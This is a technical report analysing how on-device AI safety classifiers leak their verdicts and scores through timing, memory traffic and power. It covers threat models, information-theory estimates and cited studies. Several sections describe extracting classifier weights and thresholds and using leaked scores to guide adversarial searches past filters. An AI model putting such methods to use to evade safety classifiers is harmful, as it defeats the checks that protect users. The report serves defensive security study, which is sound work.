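# Side-channel leakage from safety classifiers that share a device with a generative model, and what secure hardware can and cannot prevent

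## How a safety classifier shares a device with a generative model

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether an input to or output from a generative model is acceptable, and gives a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The generative model writes text or makes images in response to a user's request, called a prompt. In a cloud service, both models run in a data centre. On many recent phones and laptops, both run on the device, sharing its chip and battery with other programs the owner has installed. Those programs normally cannot read the classifier's data, but they may be able to measure how long it ran, how much memory traffic it caused or how much power the device drew. These measurements can depend on the verdict and so reveal information about it, which engineers call side-channel leakage.

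The arrangement became practical when models shrank. By 2026, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. At four bits each, 4 billion of them take up 2 gigabytes of memory.

Developers put the classifier on the device mainly for privacy, because a classifier in the cloud has to receive whatever it checks. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built a classifier for phone agents, which are programs that operate apps for the user by tapping and typing. They object that earlier classifiers of this sort send every screen to a remote server, including payments, messages and medical records. Developers also want the classifier to work offline. The developer guide *Apple Foundation Models*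 lists the lack of a network round trip as one advantage of Apple's on-device model, and a check that needed a server would bring the round trip back.

Shorter delay is a weaker argument for running the classifier on the device, at least for large classifiers. On a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a flagship phone chip, the classifier of Zhang and colleagues took a median of 4.7 seconds per judgment, against 5.1 seconds for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in the cloud. The phone's slower computation offset nearly all the time saved by avoiding the network. A classifier of a few million parameters would be much faster, because it usually runs in milliseconds.

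### The path of one request

Suppose someone types "today was rough" into a diary app and asks for help with an entry. The app combines these words with the developer's instructions and sends them to an operating system service. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) describes an input check that covers the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and any tool calls, which are the model's requests to outside functions. If the check classifies the input as unsafe, the app receives an error instead of text. In the simplest design, the generative model then never starts.

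If the verdict is "safe", the generative model reads the whole prompt in one pass and stores intermediate results in a working memory called the key-value cache. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, making another pass through the network for each token. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes how a daemon, or background process of the operating system, handles this decoding outside the app on Apple's devices.

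An output check follows, because a carefully crafted prompt can get past the input check. A designer can run it once on the finished answer or several times on partial text as tokens arrive. Repeated checks let the user see text sooner but require running the classifier more often. The app then shows the answer or handles the error. Apple advises developers to ignore the error if the feature started automatically, and to show an alert or offer an alternative if a user is waiting.

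A request blocked by the safety classifier can look the same to the user as one refused by the generative model. In the forum thread *Foundation Models*, the developer of a health app reported that every prompt about glucose and menstrual cycles failed on a beta version of iOS 27. The classifier had let the prompts through, but the generative model declined to answer, and the app received a different error than it would have for a block. In this report, "verdict" means only the classifier's decision. The distinction matters for leakage because the generative model must run to produce a refusal, but not when the classifier blocks the input.

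### Three kinds of classifier

The long-established design is a small neural network that ends in a classification head, a last layer that turns the network's internal summary of an item into a number. Write **x** for the summary, itself a list of numbers, and **w** for a list of learned weights of the same length. The head computes

s = σ(**w** · **x** + b)

Here **w** · **x** multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a learned constant, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The classifier compares the score, s, with a threshold and returns the verdict "unsafe" if the score is higher. A sum of 2 inside the brackets gives a score of about 0.88, which is "unsafe" at a threshold of 0.5 and "safe" at 0.9. The score therefore holds more information than the verdict, and a developer can change verdicts by moving the threshold,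 without changing the network.

Such a network processes the item in a single pass. It is fast and uses little compute, but it is hard to change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier of this type is not given the written safety policy. It infers the policy from thousands of human-labelled examples, so changing the policy requires retraining.

A language model can do the same job by generating text. The developer supplies instructions and the item, and the model's next token, "safe" or "unsafe", is the verdict. The developer can also get a score by reading the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" before it picks a token. Many such classifiers write much more than one word. Zhang and colleagues built one with between 1.6 and 2 billion parameters, depending on the version. For every proposed action, it writes an updated record of what the user has authorised,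 a rationale, a verdict, and a separate decision to allow or block. When it blocks an action, it adds feedback on the rule the action would break. Each token requires another pass through the network, so the amount of computation can depend on the decision. The team also trained a variant that writes a one-sentence rationale, for uses where delay matters.

An activation probe has almost no network of its own. It reads the generative model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes anyway on the way to its next token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, took activations from a layer in the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that sought help with cyberattacks. In the plainest version of their probe, each of the n tokens in the prompt has its own list of activations **x**₁, …, **x**ₙ, and the probe averages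 the products:

f = (1/n) Σ **w** · **x**ⱼ

The classifier then adds a constant, applies the logistic function and compares the result with a threshold, as a classification head does. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) applies the same formula to whole records of an agent's actions, after rescaling each activation to a common range and using separate validation data to choose the best layer.

The best probes of Kramár and colleagues performed comparably to prompted language models while using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Probes that had learned from short prompts did badly on long ones until the team changed how the probes combine tokens. Google has put probes of this kind into Gemini, which runs on servers. The method does not require a server, but putting a probe on a phone requires access to the generative model's activations, which in practice means building the model or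 running one with openly published weights. A probe also cannot classify a prompt until the generative model has processed it, at least up to the layer the probe reads.

Real systems mix these designs. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cites work at Anthropic that combines separate classifiers with linear probes. Some developers build a cascade, in which a fast check sends only doubtful items to a slower one.

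### Deployed and released examples

Android System SafetyCore is a Google service for devices with Android 9 or later. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, it classifies content only when an app asks it to, does so entirely on the device, and sends neither the content nor the result to Google. Google Messages uses it to blur and warn about images and videos that contain nudity. In September 2026, Android Authority's *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* reported code in an Android 17 beta that would extend the check to the system's photo picker, though Google had not released the feature. Google's help page doesn't describe the model's size or design, but the most likely design is a network with a classification head, which is commonly used for this kind of image sorting.

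SafetyCore fits the definition of a safety classifier somewhat loosely, since it checks pictures that people send one another whether or not a generative model made them. It is still a useful case because many apps may call a single classifier in a system service, and each call occupies hardware that other programs also use.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a research preview with open weights, in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters. The model takes a developer's policy and an item to classify, then writes out its reasoning and a conclusion, so the developer can change the policy without retraining it. At four bits per parameter, the smaller version would take up about 10 gigabytes, which would fit on a well-equipped laptop but on few phones. OpenAI acknowledges that the model takes considerable time and computation, and that a dedicated classifier trained on tens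 of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of all computation. Those were cloud services, but the figure suggests that a classifier's load on a device may not be negligible.

Apple's system is the closest example, since it runs a generative model and its classifiers on one phone. In June 2026 Apple announced a third generation of its models, two of which run on the device. One has 3 billion parameters, and the other has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apple calls its classifiers guardrail models and trains them for specific languages, but the announcement does not give their size. The 2025 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, mentions a multilingual adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to a larger network. The guardrails may therefore share a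 base network with other features, though Apple does not name one. The report also describes a list of overrides, terms such as slurs that trigger special handling, so a block does not always come from a neural network.

Apple's current reference page, *SystemLanguageModel*, covers versions up to iOS 27.0 and still describes guardrails as controls that flag sensitive content in both input and output. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple employee pointed to a permissive setting that developers can use for tasks such as summarising news articles, and added that the guardrails vary with the user's locale. One developer in the thread found that a beta version blocked the question "What is the capital of France?" but answered the same question about Gondor, a fictional country. The next beta answered both. An "unsafe" verdict therefore sometimes reflects the topic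 of a request and has little to do with harm.

Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* describes a single framework through which developers can use Apple's models, cloud models such as Claude and Gemini, or any other provider's model that fits the interface. A builder can therefore no longer assume that one company chose both the generative model and the classifier.

### The hardware the two models share

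A phone's main chip holds several processors. The CPU has a few general-purpose cores that run the operating system and apps. The chip also has accelerators, which are processors built for parallel arithmetic. These include the GPU, originally designed for graphics, and on most recent phones a neural processing unit (NPU), which Apple calls the Neural Engine. Apple's on-device models can use all three, according to Create with Swift's *Exploring the Foundation Models framework*. A very small classifier may need only a CPU core, but a larger one competes with the generative model, games and cameras for time on an accelerator. A shared processor's occupancy is whether it is busy and for how long. A program that sends work to a busy accelerator may find that the work takes longer.

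In a phone or a recent Apple laptop, the CPU, GPU and NPU also share one pool of main memory, an arrangement called unified memory. A desktop computer with a separate graphics card has two pools and copies data between them. The operating system and the hardware give each program its own addresses and block access to the rest, so sharing memory does not let one program read another's data. The programs still share the memory's capacity and its bandwidth, which is the amount of data it can deliver per second.

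Language models use a lot of memory bandwidth because they read nearly all the weights in use to generate each token. Apple (2025) compressed most of the weights in its 3-billion-parameter model to two bits each, or about 0.75 gigabytes in all. At an assumed twenty tokens per second, the chip reads about 15 gigabytes per second while generating an answer. This traffic does not occur if the input check blocks the request.

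Caches are small, fast memories between the processors and main memory that hold recently used data. Each CPU core has its own, and many chips add a system-level cache that the CPU, the GPU and sometimes other accelerators share. This shared cache typically holds a few tens of megabytes at most, so a model that streams hundreds of megabytes through it pushes out other programs' data. Those programs then wait longer when they next read that data.

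The data that a device loads from storage can also depend on what the user asked. The 20-billion-parameter model that Apple announced in 2026 is too large to keep in main memory, so its full set of weights stays in flash storage. A small part of the network selects the weights that suit each prompt, and the phone loads those into memory. The selection changes from time to time while the model generates its answer.

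A classifier also takes up memory, and it is not always small. A classifier with two billion parameters at four bits each takes up 1 gigabyte, more than Apple's compressed generative model of 2025. If both models do not fit in memory together, the device has to load one of them when a request arrives.

The classifier and the generative model share one battery and one limit on heat. When a phone gets too hot, it slows its processors, and every program on it slows down. *Nexus* (2026), a study of models running on phones, tested physical devices to show how real use slows a phone. Its emulated devices reproduced memory limits and the number of cores, but not heat, battery behaviour or the memory system of a real phone. The properties missing from the emulation are the ones that carry side channels, so developers have to measure a classifier's leakage on physical devices.

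### What a side channel is

A side channel is a measurable by-product of computation, such as running time, memory traffic or power use, that depends on the data being processed. Similarly, someone outside an interview room may hear nothing, yet see one candidate leave after five minutes and the next after an hour, and guess fairly well who is still being considered.

The textbook example of a timing leak is a password check that compares a guess with the stored password letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. Someone who could time the failures precisely could work out the password one letter at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this would take at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, although there are about 209 billion possible passwords. The usual fix is to compare all eight letters every time, so that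 every guess of that length takes equally long.

An attacker can steal a classifier's weights by copying its file from storage, and may also get the prompt and the score by exploiting an operating system flaw to read memory. File permissions, encryption and separate memory addresses guard against this, and protected areas of hardware, such as trusted execution environments and security chips, can guard more strongly. A side-channel attack does not need to break any of these protections. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys attacks on neural networks that require neither direct access to the model nor a software flaw. Such attacks have used timing, caches, memory access, power and electromagnetic emissions on CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators.

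Mohammadi and colleagues group the targets of these attacks into a model's architecture, parameters and inputs. A safety classifier's verdict is also a target, and it may be a single bit. An observer can often learn one bit from much cruder measurements than reconstructing billions of weights would require.

The error returned to the app that sent the request openly reveals the classifier's verdict. The side-channel concern is that the verdict could also leak to a co-resident program (an ordinary program without special privileges on the same device) or to a person nearby with a measuring instrument. Google's assurance about SafetyCore covers the content and results that the service might transmit, but not how long the classifier kept a processor busy.

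## Who could observe the classifier, and what a leaked verdict is worth

A leak matters when someone can measure it and learn something they could not have found out more easily another way. A builder therefore has to name an observer and a secret before measuring anything. The relevant secret depends on whether the observer is a game from an app store, a skilled owner of the device or a person with an antenna in the next room. In several cases, the observer could get the same information more easily by reading an ordinary file.

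An observer might want five secrets: the user's input, the verdict, the score, the threshold and the weights. The input is the prompt, answer or picture that the classifier judges, and the verdict and score are its results for that item. These three concern one user at one moment, so an observer has to be measuring at that moment to get them. The threshold and weights are usually the same on every device of a kind, so anyone who wants them can buy a phone and study it at leisure. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems. All 22 iPad model files in one of Apple's formats were identical, byte for byte, to the iPhone versions.

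On a device without special isolation for the classifier, each observer can usually get the following without a side channel:

| Secret | Co-resident program | Owner with full control | Person nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | No, unless it can read the screen | Yes | Only by seeing the screen |
| Verdict | For its own requests only | Yes | Only by seeing the screen |
| Score | Rarely | Yes, by running the model | No |
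| Threshold | From another copy of the software | Often, from a file | From another copy of the software |
| Weights | From another copy of the software | Often, from a file | From another copy of the software |

### A program on the same device

Early side-channel attacks targeted smart cards, and the attacker had to hold the card and measure it with expensive equipment. Phones removed both obstacles. In *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (2016), Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues point out that an ordinary app can take the measurements, and that an app store can deliver such an app to many people as a seemingly harmless game. Some of these attacks work from a web page, with nothing to install.

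*The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) counts untrusted code, including hostile apps, among the standard threats because Android lets people install apps from any source without central vetting.

An app already on the device may still have reason to time a classifier, because the operating system stops it from reading another program's memory but lets it see how busy the hardware is. Hadad (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, makes this argument for computers that run image-reading language models locally. Any program on a Linux computer can see how heavily the CPU is loaded, and so can time a long computation. Hardware performance counters, which record events such as cache misses, give more detail. Some systems restrict them, and on those systems an attack that uses the counters depends on a user having relaxed the setting. Hadad expects that of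 developers who run local models, but it is less plausible for the ordinary phone owner.

The objection still partly holds on a desktop. Hadad's attacker runs under the victim's own user account, so it can often open the victim's saved files directly. Android gives each app its own user ID, which prevents this and makes a side channel more attractive.

An attacker who writes a co-resident program mainly wants the user's input and the verdict, and doesn't need to measure the weights or the threshold on a stranger's phone. If the classifier is a system service, the program may also be able to submit its own inputs and receive those verdicts without using a side channel.

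An attacker may also be able to learn the verdict from the user's screen. The Hacker News' *Pixnapping Android Flaw* (2025) describes an attack in which a malicious Android app with no special permissions works out what another app is displaying, once the victim has installed and opened the malicious app. The attack recovers one pixel at a time by measuring how long the GPU takes to draw, so it is also a side-channel attack. According to CyberInsider, Google issued a first patch in September 2025, researchers found a way around it, and Google planned a second for that December. Where an attack like this works, the attacker can read the refusal, and often the prompt above it, and has little use for the classifier's timing.

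### An owner with full control

An owner who has taken full control of the operating system, known as rooting or jailbreaking, can read the memory and files of every ordinary program. Mayrhofer and colleagues place rooted devices outside Android's security model. They also treat the code and data inside apps and the system image as public, and aim only to protect them from alteration. Android's security model therefore does not guarantee that weights shipped inside an app will stay secret, even on an unrooted phone.

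Apple's files are often just as open. Agyemang and colleagues found readable, unencrypted weights in 368 of the 1,137 files they collected, and more than half of the collection came from system images that anyone can download. On a jailbroken test device, a readable settings file contained the threshold, 0.85, for a filter for American English text messages. The filter separates advertising from other messages, so it is not a safety classifier in the sense used here, but it uses a score and a threshold in the same way.

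For apps from other developers, *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a survey by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41% of apps with machine-learning models did not protect them, and that extraction still succeeded on 66% of the rest. In about 80% of the apps, then, the models were either unprotected or could be extracted anyway. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had to extract and rebuild models to add hidden ownership marks, and they completed the whole process on 327 of 403 Android apps. Encryption does make extraction harder, since an existing method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in their pilot study. But they still consider model theft unsolvable in theory without system-level protection, such as a trusted execution environment, a protected mode of the main processor whose memory the operating system cannot read. Researchers have also extracted SafetyCore's image classifier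 and manipulated it so that the protection failed.

An owner who has the classifier's weights and threshold can compute any item's score on any computer, without noise and as often as they like. An owner therefore has a reason to use a side channel only if the manufacturer has encrypted or isolated the model well enough to block direct access to it.

A phone may be controlled by its user's employer, parent or partner. Mayrhofer and colleagues list an unlocked phone in someone else's hands as a separate threat, with partner abuse and border checks as examples. Anyone holding the unlocked phone can read the conversation, which reveals far more than a list of verdicts would.

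### A person nearby

Someone near the device can measure the power it draws or the electromagnetic field around it. This requires equipment and a chosen target, and it covers one device at a time, while a malicious app can report from thousands. When Mayrhofer and colleagues discuss adversaries near a phone, they focus mostly on its radio links, such as Bluetooth and Wi-Fi.

The attacker again wants the input and the verdict, and it is easier to get them by looking at the screen or taking the phone. A camera behind the user's shoulder can capture a refusal without any signal processing. An antenna makes more sense when the screen is out of sight and the target is important enough to justify the effort. It also makes sense in a laboratory, where a competitor can open its own phone and spend weeks trying to recover weights that the manufacturer has protected.

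An attacker does not always need to be near a device to measure its power use. Spreitzer and colleagues cite work that deduced a phone's location from power figures the operating system made available to apps. A builder should therefore check what battery data software on the device can read, as well as what an instrument could measure from outside.

### When the verdict is already visible

When the classifier blocks a request, the app that sent it gets an error and the app's user may see a refusal, so neither learns anything more about that verdict from a side channel. Other parties may not already know the verdict. According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, nudity warnings in Google Messages are on by default for children with supervised accounts. A warning reveals the verdict to the child, but other apps on the phone normally can't see it, so a side channel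 would give them new information.

Some verdicts are hidden from the user too. When an app follows Apple's advice and ignores a block on an automatic feature, no suggestion appears, and the user cannot tell whether it was blocked or the feature had nothing to offer. An observer who sees the classifier run and the generative model stay idle has better evidence of a block than the user does.

Even a visible refusal does not reveal the score, and it rarely shows which check was responsible. The input check, a list of forbidden terms, the output check and the generative model can all lead to much the same message, after different amounts of computation. In a cascade, a run of the slow second check indicates that the first check's score fell in the doubtful range. An observer can learn this even when the system finally judges the item "safe" and the user sees no sign of doubt.

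Filters can also leak information through their ordinary answers, without any physical measurement. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "privacy side channel" for cases where the components around a model let an attacker learn much more about its training data, or about other people's queries, than the model alone would. These leaks come from what the added component does, so hardware without physical side channels would not prevent them.

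One of their examples is an output filter that blocks any text found in the training data. If the system produces a passage, that passage was not in the training data, while repeated failure to produce an easy passage suggests that it was. The team used GitHub Copilot's filter, which is of this kind, to estimate that the programming assistant's training data ended in October 2021.

Query filters can expose other users directly. To catch attackers who spread their attempts over several accounts, some defences store a fingerprint of every query from every user and reject new queries that resemble an old one. A rejection then shows that somebody has already sent something similar. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with 1,000 small images that stood for users' queries and 1,000 that did not, and sorted all 2,000 correctly. A phone would have the same problem if a system classifier kept one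 shared memory of recent items, perhaps to avoid judging the same picture twice. An app could submit a picture and tell from the answer, or how quickly it came, whether another app had already submitted it. Separate memories for each app would prevent this, but the classifier would have to repeat some work.

The team also showed that a guarantee proved for a model may not hold for the system around it. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one training example can affect the trained model, and smaller values of its parameter ε mean stronger protection. In one experiment, the training method guaranteed an ε of 1, but the true value was at least 7.5 once the system removed near-duplicate images before training. Isolating a classifier in secure hardware can fall short in a similar way if the software around it still reacts to the verdict where an observer can see it.

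### Two kinds of harm

One harm to the user is that a third party learns that the classifier flagged something the user wrote, received or photographed. The flag may be wrong, as with the question about the capital of France, and an observer who has only the verdict cannot tell. Google's promise not to collect SafetyCore's results implies that the verdict itself is private.

More people may be exposed to this harm in future. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, reports that the UK will legislate to require such blocking on children's phones. Child-safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn about scanning. If the classifier runs only on children's phones, its activity alone could hint at the user's age, whatever the verdict.

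The other harm is that a leak can help an attacker find the classifier's mistakes by submitting many items and using each result to choose the next. This attacker is usually the one making the requests and already sees the verdicts, so a side channel matters mainly if it also reveals the score. The score gives much more guidance. If a small change to an item moves its score from 0.91 to 0.88, the attacker can see that the change had an effect, whereas the verdict stays "unsafe" at a threshold of 0.5.

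Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how many queries an attacker needed to find slight changes to a photograph that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong category. The network sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The median search took 11,550 queries when the attacker saw the scores for every category, 49,624 with only the top category and its score, and about 2.7 million with labels alone. Labels alone therefore required more than 200 times as many queries as full scores, and the success rate fell from 99.2% to 90%.

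Both kinds of search now take far fewer queries than they did then. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) say in *Random Logit Scaling* that the best attacks using scores need dozens of queries, while attacks using labels need thousands. The earlier and later figures are for different tasks, so they can't show exactly how fast the counts have fallen, but label attacks still need roughly a hundred times as many queries as score attacks. Neither team tested a safety classifier, and the counts would differ for a classifier that has two outcomes or judges text. Attacks that see only the verdict should still need more queries than attacks that see the score, because a verdict shows only which side of the threshold the score falls on.

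The extra queries matter most when the classifier is slow. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per item, 2.7 million queries take seven and a half hours. At the 4.7 seconds taken by Zhang and colleagues' phone-agent classifier, 2.7 million queries take almost five months, while 11,550 take about 15 hours. A limit on queries would widen the difference.

Dashtbani and colleagues propose falsifying the scores a system reports while leaving the labels unchanged. They acknowledge that this does not stop an attacker who uses labels alone. It would probably not stop a side channel either, because the device still computes the true score before reporting a false one. Nor does falsifying scores hinder an attacker who has already copied the weights, which is why leaked feedback matters mainly for classifiers whose makers have kept them hidden.

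### How much one reading reveals

Information theory expresses the value of a leak in bits. One bit is what an observer gains from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses the general limit: a query with *l* possible answers yields at most log₂ *l* bits, which is one bit for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Most verdicts yield less, because the observer could have guessed them. If the classifier flags a fraction p of all items, a verdict carries on average

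H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Suppose that it flags 5% of items. Then H(0.05) = 0.216 + 0.070, or about 0.29 bits.

Learning which checks ran in a cascade can give an observer more information than learning the verdict. If the first check sends 10% of items to the second, learning whether the second check ran gives H(0.10), or about 0.47 bits. This information is about the first check's score and may reveal little about the final verdict.

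Real measurements are noisy. Suppose that an observer reads the verdict from a side channel and is wrong 10% of the time, equally often for flagged and safe items. Write e for this error rate. The share of readings that come out as "flagged" is

r = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14

and the observer's average gain, which engineers call the mutual information between the verdict and the reading, is

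I = H(r) − H(e) = 0.584 − 0.469 ≈ 0.12 bits

The noise has destroyed more than half of the information. The effect on a single accusation is more striking. Among 1,000 items, the classifier flags 50, and the observer recognises 45 of them. The observer also misreads 95 of the 950 safe items as flagged. The chance that a "flagged" reading is right is therefore

p(1 − e) / r = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

About two in three such readings are false alarms. They still have some value, since they raise the probability that this item was flagged from 5% to 32%, and someone who acts on suspicion may not wait for more. The example also shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of a leak. This observer is right 90% of the time, but someone who always guessed "safe" without measuring anything would be right 95% of the time and learn nothing.

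Repetition helps a great deal. Suppose that the observer gets nine readings of the same item, with independent errors, and goes with the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least five readings are wrong, which has the probability

E = Σₖ₌₅⁹ C(9, k) eᵏ(1 − e)⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0009

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k readings out of nine. With E in place of e, the chance that a "flagged" conclusion is right becomes

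p(1 − E) / [p(1 − E) + (1 − p)E] ≈ 98%

The majority decision carries about 0.28 of the verdict's 0.29 bits. Adding up nine gains of 0.12 bits would give an impossible total of more than one bit, because later readings mostly repeat information from earlier ones.

In attacks on seven language models, Kaneko and Baldwin's *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that when attackers adapted each query to the previous answers, the number of queries they needed was inversely proportional to the information each one leaked, so doubling the leak roughly halved the number of queries. The paper also gives a minimum number of queries, log₂(1/ε) / I, where ε is the error the attacker will tolerate and I is the information leaked per query. This is too high to be a strict minimum. A single noiseless reading of a fair coin carries one bit and is enough to determine the result, but the formula requires nearly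 seven readings to get the error down to 1%. The inverse proportion is a useful rule of thumb, but the formula does not guarantee a safety margin for builders.

The calculation for nine readings depends on the errors being independent, and Kaneko and Baldwin make a similar assumption. On a real device, errors often have a common cause. A long but harmless prompt may keep the processor busy for as long as a flagged one does, and it will do so every time. A background game, or overheating that slows the phone's processors, can distort every measurement taken in the same minute. Measuring time, memory traffic and power together does not give three independent readings if one busy processor disturbs all of them.

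Suppose half of the observer's 10% error comes from a cause that persists across all nine readings. The vote removes almost all of the other half, but the observer still misjudges about 5% of items, and the chance that a "flagged" conclusion is right drops from 98% to about 50%. More readings would not raise that chance.

A co-resident program that only observes usually gets one reading per item, because users seldom repeat a message. If the classifier checks an answer repeatedly as it is generated, the program gets several readings, but each is of a slightly different text, and the true verdict may change between them. An attacker who can submit items can get more readings by resubmitting them, unless the system stores the first verdict and reuses it instead of running the classifier again.

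A passive observer can still learn about a person from many different items. If the error rate is known, the share of "flagged" readings gives an estimate of how often the classifier really flags that person's content:

p = (r − e) / (1 − 2e)

When the classifier flags 5% of a user's items, the observer reads 14% as flagged, and when it flags 15%, the observer reads 22% as flagged. Over 200 items, chance moves the 14% figure by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction, so the eight-point gap is clear even though the observer remains unsure about each message. This estimate, too, requires largely independent errors and an error rate that the observer has measured on a similar device under similar conditions.

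## What timing reveals about the classifier

Time is the easiest thing for an observer to measure, because measuring it requires only a clock. Response time runs from when a user sends a request until the app shows an answer or an error, and both the user and the app can measure it. A co-resident program cannot observe another app's answer arriving, but it may be able to detect when a shared processor is busy.

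If an app waits two idle seconds before showing an error, response time grows by two seconds but occupancy stays the same. Evening out response times with such delays therefore does not hide differences in occupancy from a co-resident program.

No published study appears to have measured how accurately a program can infer the verdict of a safety classifier running on the same phone or laptop. The nearest evidence comes from studies of image classifiers, language models that classify text, server processors, and an Apple chip running test programs. Researchers have shown separately that a model's running time often depends on its decision and that one program can detect another's activity.

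### When the generative model stops early or never starts

The largest timing difference arises because the generative model doesn't answer a blocked prompt. Suppose an input check takes a tenth of a second and the model then writes a 200-token answer at twenty tokens per second. An allowed prompt keeps the processor busy for a little over ten seconds and a blocked prompt for a tenth of a second, so an observer can tell them apart without a precise clock.

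The observer can still misread a short run. Some allowed prompts get a one-word answer, and some users cancel. If the generative model itself declines in 20 tokens, it runs for about a second even though the verdict was "safe". If the classifier blocks 5% of prompts, and 10% of the others cause only a brief run for innocent reasons, the share of brief runs that are blocks is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 34%

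Repeated measurements would not improve this much, because a question with a one-word answer tends to get one every time.

Timing can expose filters even from across the internet. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) used response times to work out the filter stages of a commercial image service.

An output check leaves a different pattern, which depends on when it runs. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers using a classifier built for finished text can either delay the answer until the check is done or show text before the verdict is final. In either case the generative model finishes its answer, so the verdict has little effect on occupancy unless the app responds to a block with more work, such as a second attempt.

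A classifier that checks partial text can stop the generative model midway, so its verdict does affect occupancy. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built one that runs after every sentence. It stopped 95% of harmful answers before they were complete, at a median point 7% of the way through. In the example above, the model would stop after 14 tokens, or 0.7 seconds of writing instead of ten. The classifier also stopped 28.5% of harmless answers, so an observer who sees an early stop can infer the verdict more reliably than whether the content was harmful.

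An answer that a classifier stops early is easy to confuse with an ordinary short answer. Kavumba and colleagues tested their own classifier on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the unsafe content began. The largest version flagged the answer by the end of that sentence in 92.6% of cases, and the marked sentence was the first in 91% of the answers. An observer would usually see generation last only one or two sentences, as it does for many harmless replies.

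### How much the classifier writes

A network with a classification head does the same arithmetic for every item of a given size, so its running time should not depend on the verdict. A classifier that writes out its reasoning takes longer the more tokens it writes. Na timed one classifier of each kind on the same RTX A6000 GPU. The reasoning classifier, with 3 billion parameters, wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took a median of 10.12 seconds. The label-only classifier, with 2 billion parameters, took 67.6 milliseconds, about 150 times less. Both would probably be slower on a phone.

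At that speed, each token of reasoning takes about 43 milliseconds, so two explanations that differ by 20 tokens differ by about 0.85 seconds. This difference leaks the verdict only if explanations for one verdict tend to be longer. Na found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the length of the reasoning and whether the verdict was correct, but that does not show whether "unsafe" verdicts take longer to explain than "safe" ones.

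A classifier's output format can make its running time depend on its verdict. For example, the phone-agent classifier described in *MobileGrail* adds feedback when it blocks an action, so blocking takes more tokens than allowing unless the rest of the output is shorter.

Language models also have habits of their own. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, studied 12 tasks in which a model had to put a text into one of two classes and then explain its choice. One task was to decide whether two arguments were similar. For each task, the team used 200 sample inputs to find a cut-off for the length of the output, adjusted for the length of the input:

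cut-off = α × (input length) + β

They then guessed the class of 200 new inputs by checking which side of the cut-off each output fell on. With Gemma 2, an open 9-billion-parameter model from Google, the guesses were right about 63% to 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy on one task stayed close to chance throughout.

The developer's prompt strongly affected the success rate. Prompts for such tasks often include worked examples. When these gave longer explanations for the class that the model already explained at more length, the success rate rose by about 15% on average. Examples with the opposite bias brought the average down to 55%. With examples that strengthened the leak, the team also tested guessing from total time alone, without assuming that the observer could count tokens. They guessed correctly 79.7% of the time for Gemma 2 and 74.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o,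 which they timed over the internet.

None of these was a safety task, and the observer watched a network connection instead of a shared chip. But total generation time is close to what a co-resident program would learn from occupancy. The equal class sizes also make the leak look more informative than it would be if flags were rare. If only 5% of items were flagged, then at 75% accuracy only 14% of "flagged" readings would be right.

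A label-only classifier can leak facts about the input without leaking the verdict. An image adds a fixed 88 milliseconds to the running time of Na's classifier, more than doubling it, so the duration shows whether the item contained an image. Longer texts also take longer to classify.

### Cascades and early exits

A cascade makes the running time depend on the classifier's score. Na suggests running a fast classifier on everything and sending the cases where its confidence is low to a slower reasoning model or a person. When the fast classifier handed off the half of its cases in which it was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. If the second stage is a reasoning classifier like the one Na timed, a clear case takes about 0.07 seconds and a doubtful one takes more than ten seconds.

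When half of all items go to the second stage, seeing whether that stage runs also gives an observer one full bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no observation can provide. But the classifier's confidence may be low for harmless reasons. Na's classifier, for example, was less confident about images than about text, so a long run would partly indicate that the user had sent an image.

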